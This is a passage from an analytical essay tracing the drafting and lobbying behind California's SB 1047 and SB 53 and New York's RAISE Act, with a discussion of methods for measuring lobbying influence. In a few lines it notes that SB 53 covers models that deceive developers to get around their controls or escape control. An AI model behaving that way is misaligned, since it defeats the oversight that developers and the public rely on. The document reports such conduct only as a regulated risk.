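| Complaints inside the company | "a reasonable internal process through which an employee may anonymously disclose information" | "a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee may anonymously disclose information" |

The strongest evidence of copying is in the findings about the benefits of AI that open both bills, though these have no legal effect. They share 43 consecutive words, including a hope for advances in "wildfire forecasting and prevention", which two drafters are very unlikely to have written independently. The bills also share a 37-word definition of AI, but this is weaker evidence because committee staff had been pressing for a single definition in all of California's AI bills.

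SB 53 reused a phrase from SB 1047's whistleblower rules, but with a different effect. SB 1047 protected employees in general, and also contractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical harm. SB 53's new whistleblower rules protect only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The shared wording now limits protection to certain employees instead of extending it to outsiders, and everyone else at the company has to rely on general labour law. Text-matching software could find the shared phrase but would not detect this change in its effect.

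### From precautions to disclosure

SB 53 drops SB 1047's duties to take reasonable care, build in a shutdown capability, hire auditors and withhold dangerous models. A large developer must instead publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten subjects, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and securing model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It must follow the framework, but the law sets no standard for how good the framework has to be.

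The framework in SB 53 developed from SB 1047's "safety and security protocol". SB 53 still used that name in July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. Wiener changed the name and simplified the contents in September. Developers may still black out sensitive passages and must keep the full version for five years, the period Anthropic had proposed in 2024. But SB 53 omits the Attorney General's right under SB 1047 to see that version on request.

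The definition of catastrophic harm changed in stages. SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, and set a minimum of $500 million for damage. The SB 53 text of 8 July required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The privacy committee lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries from 100 to 50, so the bill would cover more disasters.

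Those losses must now come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The list omits SB 1047's final category, "other grave harms" of similar severity.

Some requirements in SB 53 have no counterpart in SB 1047. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

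### Requests that had failed in 2024

SB 53 also contains several things that Anthropic had requested in July 2024 and had either not got or got only in part:

| Anthropic's request in 2024 | California Legislature, SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| No checks on cloud customers | Checks required | No checks |
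| No liability for US military and intelligence operations | No exclusion | Excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" |
| No catch-all category of harm | "Other grave harms" | No catch-all |
| Contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Rules bound contractors and protected them | Rules do neither |

The legislature had refused four of Anthropic's fifteen requests outright. SB 53 matches three of them and part of the fourth, which would have narrowed the kinds of reports for which whistleblowers get protection. Most of these matches are weak evidence that Anthropic's requests shaped the later bill. For example, SB 53 doesn't require checks on cloud customers because it places no duties on cloud companies at all, and Wiener could have had many reasons for dropping that subject.

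The 15-day deadline is a better clue, since Anthropic had proposed that number and Wiener's text contained it by 8 July 2025. But it could also have come from the European Union's AI Act, which generally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident. The privacy committee's staff named that law among SB 53's inspirations.

The two California deadlines also apply to different events. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 allows 15 days and covers a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. Narrowing which thefts count was a larger concession than extending the deadline.

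SB 53 most resembles Anthropic's position in its enforcement provisions. It lets the Attorney General seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, ignores its own framework or fails to report an incident. In 2024, Anthropic had been willing to accept enforcement on similar grounds before any harm had occurred. But the company had also proposed liability for poor safety plans, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

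Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025. In its letter, the company contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The letter shows that Anthropic liked the new design, but not which wording, if any, it had asked for.

### The veto message and the expert report

Newsom's veto message is an obvious rival explanation, because Wiener needed the governor's signature, but it fits SB 53's general approach better than the bill's details. Newsom agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols. His most specific objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 did not fix this, since it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a test of the developer's revenue.

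After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. The report recommended more openness about risks and safety measures, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, all of which are in SB 53.

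The timing supports the view that the report influenced SB 53. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Senate passed the bill on 28 May, before the report came out. In July the bill's official subject was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", which suggests that Wiener added the safety plans and incident reports to a smaller bill. He said he had drawn on the report.

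But CalCompute and much of the whistleblower wording were already in SB 1047, so the report can't be their source. The passages that committee staff quoted from the report also contain no 15-day deadline. The report favoured independent assessment of developers and cautioned against using company size to decide who is covered, and the final law goes against it on both points. In July, staff described the bill as containing "major provisions and recommendations" from the experts, but in September they wrote that it contained "some".

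The privacy committee cited the report's doubts about relying on computing power alone when it added a revenue test, and the trade associations then quoted the report's warning against tests of that kind. Staff said they took the test's figure, $100 million a year, from a transparency proposal that Anthropic published on 7 July. This is one of the few cases in which an official document names the company behind a number in a frontier AI bill.

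### The new sponsor

Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, by then also known as Encode, sponsored SB 53 as they had SB 1047. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. The new sponsor might explain the change of approach, but nobody has published a draft from it. The two returning sponsors could equally explain what stayed the same. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader in AI* (2025), a release from an affiliate of Economic Security California Action, credits the expert report and puts CalCompute ahead of the safety rules.

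The Secure AI Project went further than most sponsors in identifying sources. In a letter with other groups, it matched parts of the bill to sentences in the expert report and said that other parts followed a Stanford index of AI companies' transparency. It had a motive to stress the bill's connection to the report, because Newsom was more likely to sign a bill that followed his own experts' advice, but readers can check most of these claims against the text.

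The sponsors' letter refers to the July version of the bill. It traces section 22757.12(c)(3) to the report's advice that developers should justify their safety decisions. In July that paragraph required a developer to explain why it had decided to release a model. The sponsors had attributed this clause more precisely than any other, but it was no longer in the bill when the Senate's floor analysis reprinted the letter in September. By then, the paragraph with that number covered whether a developer could put its disclosures in a model card, the document that companies often publish with a new model.

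### The narrowing of SB 53

In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made SB 53 stricter. It added yearly outside audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million, and required developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident put lives at risk. Staff were partly reacting to New York, where the RAISE Act set a deadline of 72 hours for all incidents. By 5 September Wiener had removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty. The committee's second *SB 53* (2025), written for the hearing on 11 September, listed these and other changes and said they were meant to "address opposition concerns", but didn't say whose concerns they were.

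The letters quoted in the two analyses allow a partial answer. The most detailed came from a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce:

| Subject | After the July hearing | September text | Closest request in the quoted letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million | None; the coalition wanted a test of risk, not size |
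| Largest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | None for a lower maximum |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | None |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The coalition opposed the Attorney General's power |
| False statements | Banned | Allowed if reasonable and in good faith | The coalition asked for a test of intent |
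| Transparency reports | Detailed results and reasoning | Summaries, which may appear in a model card | The coalition asked for both changes |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Not protected | The coalition wanted them out of the definition of "employee" |

None of the quoted letters contains a request for the three changes at the top of the table, which were also the easiest to report as weakening the bill. Timing may explain this. The coalition's first letter was about the 8 July text, so the coalition could not have used it to object to the audits, penalties and revenue test that the committee added on 16 July. Its second letter was about the September text, after Wiener had already made the cuts. Neither analysis would include an objection sent in August.

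Two of those changes also had mixed effects. The $10 million maximum had applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. The July text capped the fine for a harmless mistake at $10,000 and gave a first offender 30 days to correct it. The September text removed that grace period and set a single maximum of $1 million, with the fine depending on the severity of the violation. The coalition complained that a company could now face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

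The higher revenue threshold likewise came with new duties for smaller companies. The July text did not apply to developers with less than $100 million in revenue. Under the September text, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report and disclose incidents, whatever their revenue.

The lower half of the table is stronger evidence for the coalition's influence. In July the coalition had also listed things that the definition of catastrophic risk should exclude, including "publicly available data", "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation", apparently a slip for federal operations. The September text has an exclusion for each. Wiener could have written the first two without the coalition, because SB 1047 had contained similar exclusions. Most likely, the coalition asked for these two and a drafter took the wording from SB 1047.

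The coalition thanked Wiener in September for making the required disclosures less detailed, so it evidently saw that change as a response to its request. Wiener gave it more than it had asked for on contractors. The coalition had objected to calling contractors employees, but suggested protecting both groups under the label "covered person". The final text protects only "covered employees" and leaves contractors out. Staff pointed out that outside testers and auditors would therefore have no protection. Another opponent may have asked for contractors to be left out, or Wiener's office may have chosen the simplest way to meet the coalition's objection.

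The coalition also failed to get several things it wanted, including 60 days to correct violations and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for other people's modifications. It still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further.

The American Prospect reported that OpenAI, along with other large technology companies and their lobbyists, helped to significantly weaken California's law. OpenAI is not among the supporters or opponents on the committee's July or September lists. The report may well be right, since OpenAI could have spoken privately to Wiener's office or the governor's, but it doesn't connect OpenAI with a particular clause. Anthropic is unlikely to be the unnamed opponent, since it was not on the July list and appeared in September as a supporter.

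### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The New York bill's text was closer than SB 53's to SB 1047, Wiener's vetoed bill. It required developers to write a "safety and security protocol" and barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", both phrases from SB 1047.

The penalties in New York's RAISE Act may also come from SB 1047. California's committee staff reported that the RAISE Act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. SB 1047's maximums of 10 and 30 per cent of training cost come to the same sums for a model that cost $100 million, the minimum for coverage. The New York drafters may have turned the percentages into fixed sums. But the staff were reading an earlier print of the bill than the one Governor Kathy Hochul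 later signed, so their comparison is not a reliable guide to the final details.

New York's governor can send legislators a marked-up bill and negotiate over it before deciding whether to sign. In December 2025, several outlets reported that Governor Hochul had crossed out the whole RAISE Act and replaced it with California's SB 53. City & State (2025) received a copy of the draft and described its new language as "taken nearly verbatim" from the California law. Bloomberg Government also viewed the proposal for its article *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025).

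Other reports relied on unnamed people, but their accounts agree. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cited sources who had reviewed the document, as did Issie Lapowsky in the news site Transformer. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, cited three people familiar with the negotiations. According to The American Prospect, the "protocol" had become a "framework" and the ban on releasing dangerous models was gone. Wiener had made the same two changes between SB 1047 and SB 53.

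The source of the wording is therefore fairly certain, but it is less clear who persuaded Hochul to use it. Bloomberg Government noted that her proposal removed provisions the technology industry had opposed. That is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with Hochul wanting companies to face the same rules in both states. None of these reports names a company that suggested the replacement.

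New York legislators thought California's law was too weak and negotiated some stricter measures back in. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the resulting law was based on SB 53, with a handful of additions. Announcing the agreement, Hochul said developers would have 72 hours to report incidents. New York therefore kept the deadline from SB 1047 that Wiener had given up in California.

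Comparing SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 would wrongly suggest that New York had ignored the California law. She signed the June text on the understanding that legislators would replace it, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* cautioned that the agreed revisions were not yet law. Legislators introduced the replacement on 6 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes in an update, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended law closely tracks SB 53 but differs in a few important ways.

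Copying on this scale also lets a group influence laws in states where it did not lobby. If the Chamber's coalition obtained an exclusion in California and New York copied the clause, the coalition benefited in New York without having to ask for it there. A researcher who looked only for requests to New York legislators would not find where the clause came from.

If another frontier AI bill from 2026 shares SB 53's definition of AI, that is weak evidence of copying, because so many California bills use the same definition. A shared inconsistency would be stronger evidence. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice. In the main chapter, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, while in the whistleblower chapter property damage is enough. The drafters probably narrowed one definition in September and overlooked the other. A bill from another state with the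 same mismatch would almost certainly have copied it from California, either directly or through another state's bill.

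## When does a matching request prove influence?

When two laws share an odd mistake, one drafter almost certainly copied the other. Matching requests seldom provide such clear evidence of influence. Anthropic asked for fifteen changes to SB 1047 and got eleven at least in part, but the count would be the same if Wiener had not read Anthropic's letter and had made every change for other reasons.

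The count measures preference attainment, which is how close the final text comes to what an actor asked for, whatever the reason. Influence also requires that the actor helped cause that result. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. An organisation can get what it asked for without influence if others would have made the change anyway. It can also have influence even if it gets none of the changes it asked for. If the California Chamber of Commerce had talked the Assembly out of lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, no version of the bill would show it.

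### Three ways to measure influence

Researchers who use process tracing follow a decision step by step, from what a group wanted, through its contacts with officials, to the result. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists and the Single European Act, a treaty of the 1980s that revived European integration. Cowles argued that the industrialists helped get the treaty passed because they had access to the main decision-makers, their ideas appeared in the decisions, and their campaign coincided with the revival.

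Process tracing lets a researcher weigh rival explanations closely, but it needs evidence for every step. If a group lobbied in private, evidence for one step will be missing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the group had no influence. Researchers also disagree about how much influence is enough to count. An association of oil companies fought off a European compensation fund for oil spills and got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. One researcher still judged it not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thought a group that achieved its aims should count as highly influential.

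The simplest approach is to ask people, usually in a survey, who had influence. Their answers can cover every channel, including private ones, but they measure perceptions. Dür found that campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained of having little say over European trade policy and thought the other had a great deal. Officials' perceptions are also biased. *Explaining why public officials perceive interest groups as influential*, which covers 103 groups and 28 European legislative proposals, links a group's perceived influence partly to whether officials regard it as an insider.

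Preference attainment, the remaining approach, compares what groups wanted with what they got. Dür had used it on 19 aspects of the European Union's position in world trade talks. Request matching applies the same approach on a small scale. Because preference attainment uses only the result, it can detect the effect of secret lobbying, but it also attributes to groups changes they did not cause. Dür therefore expects it to overestimate influence and process tracing to underestimate it, and recommends using both. He gives no general rule for cases where the two disagree.

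Software can extend preference attainment to far more documents than a person could code. *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis* (Klüver 2009) proposed using it to estimate groups' policy positions from their own texts and compare them with the final policy. Unlike a search for copied clauses, this method can show that a group's position is close to the final policy even when the two texts share no sentences. But it still measures closeness, which can mislead about influence even when the estimated positions are correct.

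On a made-up scale, "no law" is at 0, Anthropic's preferred version of SB 1047 is at 4 and the July text is at 10. Anthropic described the August text as halfway between its preferred version and the July text, which puts it at 7.

| Actor | Preferred position | Distance from the August text (7) | Distance after the veto (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of the July text | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 | 4 |
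| Opponent of any law | 0 | 7 | 0 |

In August the opponent appears to be the least influential of the three, yet fear of that opponent might be the only reason the text moved from 10 to 7. Dür notices this problem in a method that compares pairs of actors to see whose position was closer to the decision. When its inventors applied it to the 1992 climate treaty, the United States scored well below the European Union and Japan, and Dür suspects that the score was low because the United States held an extreme position.

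After the veto, the opponent has a perfect score even if it never contacted anyone. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found, using simulations and European data, that assessments of success also depend on whether researchers consider the reversion point, which is what happens if no decision is reached. For SB 1047, the reversion point was no law. Anthropic was 3 points from the August text and 4 from no law, so on this scale the amended bill was slightly better for the company than no bill. Anthropic told Newsom roughly the same thing.

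All three approaches assume that groups lobby to change policy. Dür cites the political scientist David Lowery, who doubts that they always do, since a group may also lobby to attract members or satisfy those it has. If a trade association writes mainly to reassure its members, we can infer little about its power from a low score for its letter. In a review that Dür quotes, Lowery and his colleagues also found "hardly any research" specifically on how lobbying affected European policy.

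### Who wins in Washington

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is a much larger study, set in the United States. To avoid choosing famous fights, the researchers drew organisations from federal lobbying reports and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had dealt with most recently. They followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and identified 2,221 advocates. They grouped these advocates into 214 "sides", each containing everyone who wanted the same result on an issue.

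Money was a weak predictor of success. No measure of an organisation's resources had a correlation with success as high as 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The side with more of a given resource won 45 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the resource. Allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs, helped more. Defending existing policy was one of the best predictors of success.

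One reason is that lobbying attracts opposition, so a side often spends heavily because its rivals do. A well-funded side can also lose without an opponent. Nearly 100 groups backed the repeal of a 3 per cent tax on telephone bills, and the House passed the repeal with two votes against. The bill then stalled in the Senate until the budget surplus had gone.

Baumgartner and colleagues measured whether a side got its way, so by definition everyone on a side has the same result. Their study is therefore a poor guide to who caused a particular clause. For example, Anthropic and the California Chamber of Commerce were on the same side about perjury, so both would have counted as winners under the study's method.

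The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the study with one by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared the positions of leading interest groups and industries with policy on more than 2,000 opinion poll questions. They concluded that organised interests do have influence. The two results are compatible because the first study concerns whether the richer side wins a given fight, while Gilens and Page's concerns whether policy tends to agree with the most powerful groups.

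### Putting numbers on a match

A match is better evidence of influence when it would have been unlikely without the request. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. In odds form it is:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if the claim is true ÷ chance of a match if it is false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose that, before reading the August text, a researcher gives even odds, 1 to 1, that Wiener's office took a particular change from Anthropic's letter. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

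The letter asked for the removal of perjury and other criminal penalties. If the office was acting on that request, the new text would very probably omit them, say with a probability of 0.9. But the Chamber had already complained about criminal liability, and Wiener had promised to restructure enforcement, so the penalties might well have been removed anyway. If the probability of that was 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, the match raises the probability that the office acted on the letter from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent.

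The letter also proposed $10 million as part of the threshold for treating a fine-tuned model as new. If the office was using the letter, this figure had a good chance of appearing, say 0.8. If it was not, someone else would have had to want a dollar minimum and choose the same sum. An estimate of 0.1 seems reasonable for that, since ten million is a round number. The likelihood ratio is then 8, which raises the probability that the office used the letter from 50 to 89 per cent.

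If an association of open-source developers had proposed $10 million in June, the chance of seeing the figure without Anthropic's help might rise to 0.4. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 2 and the probability to 67 per cent, even though the letter and the bill would be the same.

| Match | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Result from 50% | Result from 25% |
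|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury penalties removed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 33% |
| $10 million for fine-tuning | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89% | 73% |
| The same, after an earlier request by someone else | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% | 40% |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the researcher's initial estimate. A researcher who initially gave the claim a 25 per cent chance of being true would still consider it unlikely after the perjury match.

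The figure of 0.1 may be too low, because committee staff quoted only extracts from earlier letters, and someone could have suggested the sum by telephone. Even then, the 89 per cent applies only to the claim that the number came from the letter. The idea of protecting people who fine-tune models, and the rule that contains the number, could have come from elsewhere.

Further independent evidence multiplies the odds again. If an aide to Wiener said that the $10 million came from Anthropic, and the aide was three times as likely to say so if it was true than if it was false, the odds would rise from 8:1 to 24:1, a probability of 96 per cent. Two newspapers quoting the aide would not raise the odds further, because both would be relying on the same statement.

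Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, caution that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, but they still think the exercise can help locate disagreements. Two people who argue about whether Anthropic got the perjury penalties removed may differ only on how likely Wiener was to drop them anyway, and they can then look for evidence on that.

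### Five ways a match misleads

Process tracing has its own names for strong and weak evidence. BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* lists four tests, which differ in what a pass or a failure proves:

- A hoop test looks for something that must be there if the claim is true. Failing it sinks the claim, but passing it proves little. A company must have made its request before the decision, for example.
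- A smoking-gun test looks for something that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, such as an email in which Wiener's aide pastes a company's clause into a draft. Finding it all but settles the matter, while not finding it means little.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. A drafting log that named the person behind every change would do this.
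- A straw in the wind supports a claim slightly without ruling it in or out.

Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reports that Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute used to work for the Assembly privacy committee, which in June 2024 proposed the mandatory audits that the Institute had asked for. This is weak evidence of influence. Klein's old job may have made it easier to arrange a conversation with the committee's staff, but they could have read the Institute's proposal in the Senate analysis instead.

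The tests help with the most common ways a match can mislead. One is that legislators had already decided on the change. Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* noted that removing the Frontier Model Division was likely to make SB 1047 cheaper, which mattered because the state was short of money. If the Appropriations Committee had decided on this by early July, Anthropic was asking for a change already decided when it wrote its letter of 23 July. The hoop test here is whether the company's first contact came before the committee's decision. That contact may be earlier than the letter, and the decision may be much earlier than the published text. A dated committee draft would show when the committee decided.

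When several organisations ask for the same change, evidence that one had influence doesn't count against the others. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) distinguishes rival explanations that exclude each other from "coincident" ones, which contribute to a result independently. Proof that the Chamber's complaint led Wiener to drop the perjury penalties would not show that Anthropic's had no effect. The researcher needs a separate test for each organisation, ideally a smoking gun such as a detail that only one of them had asked for. Sometimes either request alone would have been enough. The bill would then have been the same if only Anthropic or only the Chamber had asked, so the researcher should conclude that they caused the change together, not that neither had any influence.

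Letters may also ask for more than the writer wants. Dür distinguishes the positions that groups take, which may be strategic, from their underlying preferences. A company that could accept five days to report an incident might ask for fifteen and concede the other ten in bargaining. He also notes that a group which wins on only 20 per cent of issues may have won on all the ones it cared about. The best evidence of a company's preferences would be a ranked list it wrote for itself before negotiations began. Without one, a researcher can look at how the company reacted when its requests failed. Anthropic told Newsom in August that the burdens of the provisions it had failed to change were "likely to be manageable". This is only weak evidence that those requests mattered less to it, because a company that might soon be subject to the bill had reason to be gracious.

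A writer may request something different from what they want. In the same session, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal proposed fining social media companies up to $1 million for harms to children. Meta and others lobbied on the bill, and the Senate Appropriations Committee lowered the fines and made the legal test harder to meet. Pluribus News reported that these amendments "hewed closely to Meta's recommendations". Lowenthal said they had completely changed the bill's intent, and shelved it. A researcher who matched requests to amendments would credit Meta with reducing the fines, but because the bill was shelved, there were no fines. Any claim that Meta hoped for this outcome would be a guess.

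A request can also match an amendment because the senator's staff and a company had already agreed on the wording in a private meeting, and the company then wrote a letter to put the request on file. The company influenced the text, but the letter did not, so anyone who dates the influence from the letter will look for its causes in the wrong weeks. This explanation must also pass a hoop test. If a letter merely recorded a deal, its requests should match what the parties had agreed, and nearly all of them should be granted. The legislature refused four of Anthropic's fifteen requests outright, so the letter as a whole did not record a finished deal, although some items in it could have.

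Finally, the letter and the bill may share a source, such as the companies' promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. A match is then better evidence of influence where the letter departs from the older document. If Anthropic had misdescribed the Seoul promise and the August text of the bill had repeated the error, that would be almost conclusive evidence that the bill drew on the letter.

### Influence that leaves no wording

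Every test so far begins with a change in the text, but some of the most effective lobbying happens before there is a text, or prevents one. Dür describes a proposal that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had shaped it before publication. Officials may also leave something out because they expect a fight. Dür's example is European farm policy, where the Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies would react to any reform.

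The twelve versions of SB 1047 cannot show what Wiener decided not to propose in February. A researcher would need his office's drafts from the autumn of 2023, or interviews with the people involved about ideas they dropped. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether they dropped an idea because they expected a company to object or because they thought it was a bad idea.

A possible veto works in the same way. Pluribus News reported that Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had effectively killed an AI bill that year by threatening to veto it. It also noted that Newsom had signalled he was wary of rules that might stifle investment in AI in California. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, so some of the August amendments may have been aimed at the governor. This is a guess, because no public document shows that Newsom's office asked for any of them. If it is right, a company that had convinced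 Newsom of a point in the spring could have changed the August text without writing to Wiener.

The evidence is better for SB 53, because by then Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and published his reasons. But the risk of a second veto was only one of several pressures on Wiener.

### The veto

A Senate analysis cited by Pluribus News counted more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed to SB 1047, more than three times the number of supporters. Many of the opponents wanted Newsom to veto the bill, as he eventually did. Because so many wanted the same outcome, the match between their request and his decision is almost no evidence that any one of them influenced him.

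The letter from members of Congress is the best documented of these appeals. On 15 August eight Democrats from California's delegation told Newsom that the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". They said they would support a veto if the Assembly passed it "in its current form". The Appropriations Committee approved the amendments that same day, but the new text appeared only four days later, so the members were probably describing the July version. The Assembly never passed that version, so their condition for supporting a veto, strictly read, was never met, although they may have disliked the amended bill just as much.

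Newsom's stated reasons don't clearly show the letter's influence either. His veto message, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, mentions the danger of curtailing innovation, which is close to the members' worry about the economy. But his main complaint is that the bill covered only the largest models, whereas the members reportedly objected that it did too much. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, wrote that nobody had wanted the bill rejected for doing too little about small models. He was nearly right, though Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology told Pluribus News that the bill's scope was "too narrow". Mock may have meant the harms it covered rather than the size of the models.

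Alexander suspected that donors were the real reason. The parts of his account that concern individual donors are much less certain than the public appeals:

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom in favour of a veto | Documented; Pluribus News quotes the letter |
| The investor Ron Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 and rallied technology companies to it | Stated as fact by Astral Codex Ten |
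| Conway lobbied against SB 1047 | Astral Codex Ten writes that he "apparently" did |
| Newsom vetoed the bill because he owed Conway favours | Surmise |
| Something similar applies to the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan | Surmise; Alexander writes "probably" |

The theory can be true only if Conway supported Newsom and opposed the bill, so these two conditions are hoop tests. If Alexander has his facts right, the theory passes both, but it would also pass if Conway's opinion had made no difference. A smoking gun might be a message from Conway followed by a change in Newsom's position, or an aide's account of such a change, but nothing like this is public.

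Newsom may also have needed no persuading to veto the bill. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, predicted the veto because he thought Newsom regarded the technology industry as the "crown jewel" of the state's economy. Donors could still have mattered by helping to keep a governor with that view in office. Dür counts influence over who makes the decisions as a separate channel, which can operate without any favour or any conversation about the bill.

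The opponents' arguments also had a common source. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had attacked the bill in an opinion article for Fortune. A report excerpted in Astral Codex Ten notes that the members' letter and Nancy Pelosi's statement both cited her prominently, so Li, the members and Pelosi were not independent of one another in opposing the bill. On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li among his new advisers on AI. This makes it plausible that her view influenced him, but he could have chosen her because she already agreed with him.

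### Who gets the credit and the blame

Few internal records are available, so much of the evidence about SB 1047 comes from people who stood to gain from their version of events. Wiener gained from naming Anthropic as a contributor, and from naming many others alongside it. Dan Hendrycks of the Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, told Pluribus News that the same amendments reflected "months of constructive dialogue with industry, startup, and academic stakeholders", and he named no company in the quoted statement. That account suited the Action Fund, which did not want to look as if it had given in to one developer's letter.

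Anthropic had reasons to claim some credit, but not too much. Visible results would show legislators that the company was worth negotiating with, but appearing to have written the rules for its own industry would confirm critics' fears of regulatory capture. Its statement that "many of our amendments were adopted while many others were not" suited both interests.

The bill's opponents could exaggerate Anthropic's part in the amendments to argue that the bill now served a large developer, or play down the changes to explain why they were still opposed. After the veto, supporters were tempted to blame their opponents' influence, because losing to rich men who are owed political favors is easier to accept than losing the argument. Alexander attributed the defeat to the opponents' decades of work on "political clout". Klein, whose institute backed the bill, attributed the scale of the opposition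 to venture capital firms and their network of companies.

Testimony can still be strong evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, because people seldom invent such statements. Wiener would have liked to announce that Anthropic was satisfied, so his admission that the amendments did not include everything the company wanted is believable. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was probably worth having, but it also blamed the bill's proponents for underrating the danger of burdensome rules "until very late in the process". A company that only wanted to please the bill's author would have left that out. Alexander's admission that he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill is credible because it weakens his own theory.

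Agreement between opponents is valuable for the same reason. Calvin and Pirate Wires disagreed about nearly everything, but both reported that Wiener had approached the Center for AI Safety first. Wiener and Anthropic were on different sides in negotiating the August amendments, yet they gave the same account of the outcome, and the text supports it. Such agreement is weaker evidence when one source relies on another, as Ball relied on Gorrell.
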